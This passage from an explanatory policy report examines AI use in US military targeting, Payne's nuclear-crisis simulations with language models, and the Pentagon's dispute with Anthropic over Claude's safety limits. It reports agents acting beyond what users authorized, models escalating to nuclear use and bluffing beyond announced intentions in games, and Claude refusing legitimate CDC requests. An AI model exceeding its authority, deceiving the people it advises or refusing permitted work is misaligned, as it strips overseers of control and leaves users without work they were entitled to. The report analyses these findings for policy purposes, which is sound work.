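The full report might settle this. KEYT reports that the investigators gave their findings in April to Central Command, which ran the campaign. The command's head said on May 19 that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it by late November.

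The House version of the defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon still called the investigation "ongoing" in October, so it might delay that deadline by not finishing it.

### How many mistakes a reviewer would have to catch

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Human reviewers catch 30 percent of the wrong targets and reject 5 percent of the 900 valid ones. The military then strikes 70 wrong targets and does not strike 45 valid ones. Of its 925 strikes, 7.6 percent are wrong, compared with 10 percent without review.

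If the reviewers still reject 45 valid targets, the result depends on how many wrong ones they catch:

| Wrong targets caught | Wrong strikes | Share of all strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9.5% |
| 30% | 70 | 7.6% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.2% |

Giving each target ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would take 167 hours, or about 21 people each working one eight-hour shift. The military could staff that, but the extra time would help only if reviewers caught a larger share of the mistaken targets, and they might not if they spent it rereading the same file.

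Adding reviewers is a poor substitute for better information. Suppose seven people check each target, their mistakes are unrelated, and any of them can veto it. They would let only about 8 wrong strikes through, but they would also reject about 270 valid targets. In practice, their mistakes would be related because they would all read the same file.

A second check could catch more errors if it used an independent source. If it used fresh imagery and caught 80 percent of the wrong targets that the first reviewers missed, wrong strikes would fall from 70 to 14. All 70 would remain if it relied on the same outdated database, as the repeated reviews of the school may have done.

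The number of wrong strikes also depends on how many targets the software nominates. At the same error rate, 3,000 nominations would include 300 errors. To keep wrong strikes at 70, reviewers would have to catch 77 percent of the errors instead of 30 percent, and the same staff would have a third as much time for each target.

### What a law could usefully require

The evidence best supports checking targets against a second source, provided that source is independent and current. The information that could have saved the school was already in the analyst's note and on the school's website. The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places. A former official at its civilian protection office told the Associated Press that the list was widely known to be out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Hegseth cut the office.

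Lawmakers worried about AI could easily require the wrong kind of second source. The House bill's five-year rule would accept data that AI did not exclusively generate as a second source. The faulty target database would probably qualify because it relies heavily on manual entry. A rule on the age of the data and on whether the two sources share an origin would have been more relevant to Minab.

Time matters in air defense, where a crew may have only a minute, but long surveillance can also end in a wrongful strike. In August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours before destroying it with a missile that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. No study in a military setting shows how many minutes a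 reviewer needs, so a fixed minimum in law would be a guess. Requiring enough time to consult a second source would be easier to defend.

The West Point experiment and the British inquiry provide moderate support for training. Both suggest that operators should know how thoroughly the military has tested a system and should practice on false alarms as well as real threats. It is still an assumption that a cadet's caution would last through months of approving targets that are nearly always correct.

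The main argument for limiting the number of targets is that AI lets far fewer people process them. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army unit using Maven matched the performance of a targeting operation from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That may leave far fewer people who could notice that a building is a school. No experiment has shown how the share of mistakes that reviewers catch falls as the number of targets per reviewer rises. A cap on targets would also be hard to set in a large war, and a ratio of reviewers to targets might work better.

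The Pentagon could measure how often human reviewers catch mistaken targets. Airport security software inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see and records how many they miss. During exercises, the military could plant known mistakes, such as a school with an outdated label, in the target lists its reviewers see. A law requiring such tests would give Congress a measure of how well human approval works, which neither side in this debate now has.

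## Evidence on model reliability and the cost of safety restrictions

Anthropic considers present models too unreliable for weapons that operate without human supervision, while the Pentagon considers a supplier's limits on use a danger to its operations. Both are partly factual claims, but there is little public evidence on either, and much of it comes from Anthropic and the Pentagon themselves.

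### Two kinds of software

A loitering munition needs a small program that recognizes targets in a camera image and another that steers toward them, not a language model like Claude. Both programs have to work within a fraction of a second, perhaps on a cheap chip with no radio link. A language model produces text, computer code or instructions for other programs. The military mostly uses such models for tasks further removed from the strike, to summarize intelligence, compare plans or rank targets.

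Engineers can test vision software on thousands of labeled images and count its mistakes, but the resulting error rate holds only for similar images. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental targeting program that had learned from images taken at one angle. When the angle changed, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but put its accuracy at 90 percent. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so that figure is a poor guide to a weapon built in 2026. This type of failure is still worth testing for, because an enemy will try to make its vehicles look unlike the training images.

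A language model's mistakes are harder to count. It may invent a fact or reason its way to a bad plan, and competent officers may disagree about whether the plan is bad. Evidence about how well a language model plans or ranks targets doesn't show whether a munition will correctly identify a rocket launcher, or vice versa. Anthropic's argument about reliability therefore applies to Claude and similar models, but doesn't establish how well most autonomous weapons work.

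Some systems combine the two. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported on a $100 million Pentagon contest for software that would turn spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms. If a language model misunderstood an order, the drones could attack the wrong place even if they recognized everything correctly.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

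On each turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score of up to 1,000 to measure escalation, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

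| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side. The models de-escalated only by reducing violence, and the mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

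GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 percent of games without one. It won most of its games with a deadline but lost every game against another model when there was none. Payne warns that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

The table makes GPT-5.2 look more willing to start a full nuclear war than it was. Payne's rules included random accidents that occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars began that way. The actions it had chosen, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, were still worrying. Gemini was the only model to choose full nuclear war, and it did so by the fourth turn. In some footnotes, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose it too, but he explains the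 accidents in the main text.

The figures for tactical use may also be too high. Payne seems to count any action above a certain score as tactical use, so a model that went straight to threatening a strategic strike would be included even if it had not used a nuclear weapon.

The models' forecasts of their rivals are more relevant to how the military might use them as advisers. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on the 1,000-point scale in games without deadlines, but a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong when a commander most needs the forecast. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won.

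#### From a game to a real crisis

Each percentage in the top three rows of the table is based on only 14 appearances by a model, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude never reached full nuclear war, but a model that did so in one game out of ten would still avoid it in all 14 games almost a quarter of the time.

The setting may also have encouraged escalation. Payne put the models in crises between nuclear powers, gave one of the two countries a risk-tolerant leader and scored the games as wins and losses. Nobody could overrule a model the way a president can overrule an adviser. He calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders knew that millions could die. It would be better to compare the models with people playing the same game, but his tournament had no human players.

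In the games, Claude's actions matched its announced intentions 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but it often went further than it had announced once a crisis turned nuclear. It was deceiving an opponent in a game that allowed bluffing, which is not evidence that a model would deceive an officer who asked it for advice.

The Pentagon also uses Claude Gov, which Anthropic trains differently from the commercial model Payne tested, and all three companies have since released newer models. His results are a good reason to test a model under time pressure before letting it advise on a crisis, but they can't be used to predict how often it would recommend a nuclear strike.

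Other research has produced some similar findings. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. Some models, including Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. A government that switches suppliers might get different advice on the same crisis. The models also tended to recommend less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Vincent cites research from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on a bias toward escalation under time pressure. Payne cites two studies from 2024 that found escalatory behavior in older models. One of them compared models with national security experts and found the models more aggressive.

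Payne's tournament gives some support to both sides of the guardrail dispute. Safety training did not keep the models from choosing nuclear weapons, which supports Anthropic's caution about what models can do reliably. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signaled and practiced restraint, its opponents learned to exploit this, and it lost every game. A Pentagon official could fairly ask whether training a model to be cautious might also make its military advice worse. Payne cannot answer that because he did not compare versions of the same model with different safety training.

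### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, all found that AI agents sometimes acted beyond what their users or testers had authorized. These findings concern work on computers. They are relevant to the agents Hegseth wants to use in battle management, which would have to stay within orders over many steps, but they are not evidence about the guidance software in a drone.

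Small error rates add up over tasks with many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. In an unsupervised system, the next 40 steps may rely on a mistake made at step 10. A person who checks the result at that point can prevent some of the damage.

The Pentagon has better evidence about the models it uses than outsiders do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and its cloud providers evaluate each new version of Claude by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its behavior with baseline results and human responses. The court did not report any scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests covered choosing targets, or how the model performed if they did.

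In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon cleared Claude at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. That clearance concerns how well a system protects data, not how reliable its outputs are, so a cleared system can still recommend the wrong target.

Anthropic also told the court that, apart from the argument over limits, its government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance. The government did not dispute this. This feedback is good evidence that Claude was useful for its existing uses, but weak evidence about a use that Anthropic had always prohibited.

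Michael's memorandum also raised a concern about "drift", the possibility that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. According to undisputed evidence in the California case, a deployed Claude model is static and cannot change or degrade on its own. It can still become less useful as the world changes. For example, a model trained before an enemy fields a new missile may lack information about that missile, and new data would help fill the gap.

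### Which tasks Claude refused

In the California case, the government repeatedly cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The court did not specify which prompts Claude refused. A plausible guess is that they were about dangerous pathogens, since public health officials have good reason to ask about them and developers train commercial models to be careful with such questions.

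During the contract negotiations, Anthropic told the Pentagon that the CDC problem was "now almost resolved". The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency disliked the solution or thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or negligently. The refusals presumably delayed some work, but the court did not say how much. They show that a guardrail on the commercial model can hinder a legitimate government user, but they are little evidence of how much guardrails hinder the military, which uses Claude Gov.

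Anthropic also resolved the refusals that the D.C. Circuit majority cited against it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The law firm does not name the refused tasks, which may include the CDC's. Refusals that a developer later fixes still cause problems, but usually only temporary ones.

The harm from refusals depends on what the model refuses and how easily staff can work around it, as well as on how often it refuses. Suppose military staff send a model a million prompts a day and it refuses one in a thousand. If most of those 1,000 refusals concern routine writing, and staff can get an answer by rephrasing the request, they are mainly an annoyance. But if ten come from an air defense crew that has a minute to act, people could die. To measure the harm, the Pentagon would need to record what each person was trying to do, whether it was lawful, and how long it took to get the work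 done another way.

Anthropic's two contractual limits have a different drawback, because they can stop people from trying a use at all. An analyst who thinks a search might count as mass surveillance may never type the prompt, so the logs would show no refusal. The California court's account of the facts includes no example of a military operation that either limit prevented. Some examples may be classified, but the government could have described them to the court under seal.

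Thayer worries about uncertainty over a supplier's limits. This uncertainty can hamper commanders even if no mission is canceled, because they plan around what they expect to be available. They might prepare a backup that turns out to be unnecessary, or avoid relying on a model that would have worked. These effects are very hard to measure.

### What Anthropic could change after delivery

The largest operational harm the government described was losing Claude in the middle of a battle. Michael made this claim in a March 17 declaration and dropped it within a week. The government later told the California court that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

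In April, the D.C. Circuit told the parties to address whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. In that court too, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could affect deployed models. The evidence that Anthropic has no such access came from the company itself, but the government did not contradict it despite having a strong incentive to.

Given the concession, safety restrictions are unlikely to lead to a sudden shutdown of Claude Gov, but this may not hold for other arrangements. A developer could more easily restrict a model that runs on its own cloud, so the Pentagon would have to assess the risk for each supplier and contract.

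### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The D.C. Circuit wrote in its April order that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That phrase is broad enough to cover both planning a strike and ordering fuel.

In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic declined to say whether Claude had been used in any particular operation. Claude's role in the raid is not publicly known. It might have helped choose the route or merely summarized documents, and these uses would support very different conclusions about its military value.

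News reports also connected the raid with Michael's complaint that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The California court did not name the operation, and it noted that the record does not show what worried the executive. The military would probably want to hear doubts about whether Claude could do the job, but if the executive was questioning the morality of the raid, the Pentagon's fear of a supplier that judges its operations is easier to understand.

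The evidence on Iran is somewhat better. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Central Command was using Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles when the war began. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* described Claude as still in use in the conflict after the April 8 ruling. Fox News reported that the military itself confirmed using "advanced AI tools", a phrase that doesn't identify which model it used for which task.

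Even the more detailed accounts of Maven, Palantir's targeting system, don't separate Claude's contribution from that of the surrounding software. Maven's speed is therefore not a measure of Claude's accuracy, and the strike on the Minab school is not evidence that Claude made an error. The military could compare Claude's recommendations with later damage assessments, but the results would probably be classified.

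If the reports are right, the military used Claude in a major raid and then in a war despite Anthropic's two limits. That counts against the claim that the limits made Claude unfit for military work. But it doesn't rule out a smaller drawback, such as planners having to use a slower tool for the tasks Anthropic prohibited.

### What it costs to replace Claude

On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by September 1. The order also covered defense contractors. The preliminary injunction in California complicated the order three weeks later, though the separate FASCSA designation stayed in force. The Associated Press reported on September 25 that the Pentagon had begun removing Claude earlier in the year and could now continue, so the removal was evidently still unfinished.

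The California court's account of the disruption gives no figure for what the switch cost the Pentagon, but it gives some idea of where the money and time would go. Trade associations for government contractors described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray". Some of their members had to reengineer products they sold to the government because those products contained Claude or were created with it. The associations, which filed a brief in the case, had an interest in stopping the government from treating another supplier the same way.

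Civilian agencies had to make similar changes. On March 2, three days after Trump's order to stop using Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. One company that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. None of these examples includes a price for the replacement or a measure of whether it worked as well.

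A rough estimate for replacing Claude in a single system would have to include the work of switching as well as the new subscription. Engineers would connect the new model and rewrite the prompts that worked with Claude. The Pentagon would test the model for security and accuracy, and staff would learn its weaknesses. During the change, the office might run both models or do without either. The switch might take a few days of work for a system that summarizes emails, but could take months for one that ranks targets.

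The government kept using Claude Gov after the designation, which is some evidence that it was difficult to replace. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the D.C. Circuit majority considered the continuing work limited, but the firm seems to doubt this. The amount of continuing work affects the estimate, because replacing a tool that few people used would cost little.

Switching from Claude may be easier now than it was in February. Vincent reports that the Pentagon's May agreements with eight companies cover its classified networks. Some of the eight, such as Nvidia and Oracle, mainly supply chips or cloud computing, but the agreements still gave the Pentagon several possible sources of a replacement.

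Only part of the cost of replacing Claude is attributable to Anthropic's guardrails, because the abrupt orders of February and March added to it. Anthropic had offered to help with a transition, and the Pentagon could have replaced its products system by system through ordinary purchasing while contractors finished their current work. A fair estimate would compare the actual switch with a gradual one and attribute to the guardrails only what the Pentagon would have had to spend either way.
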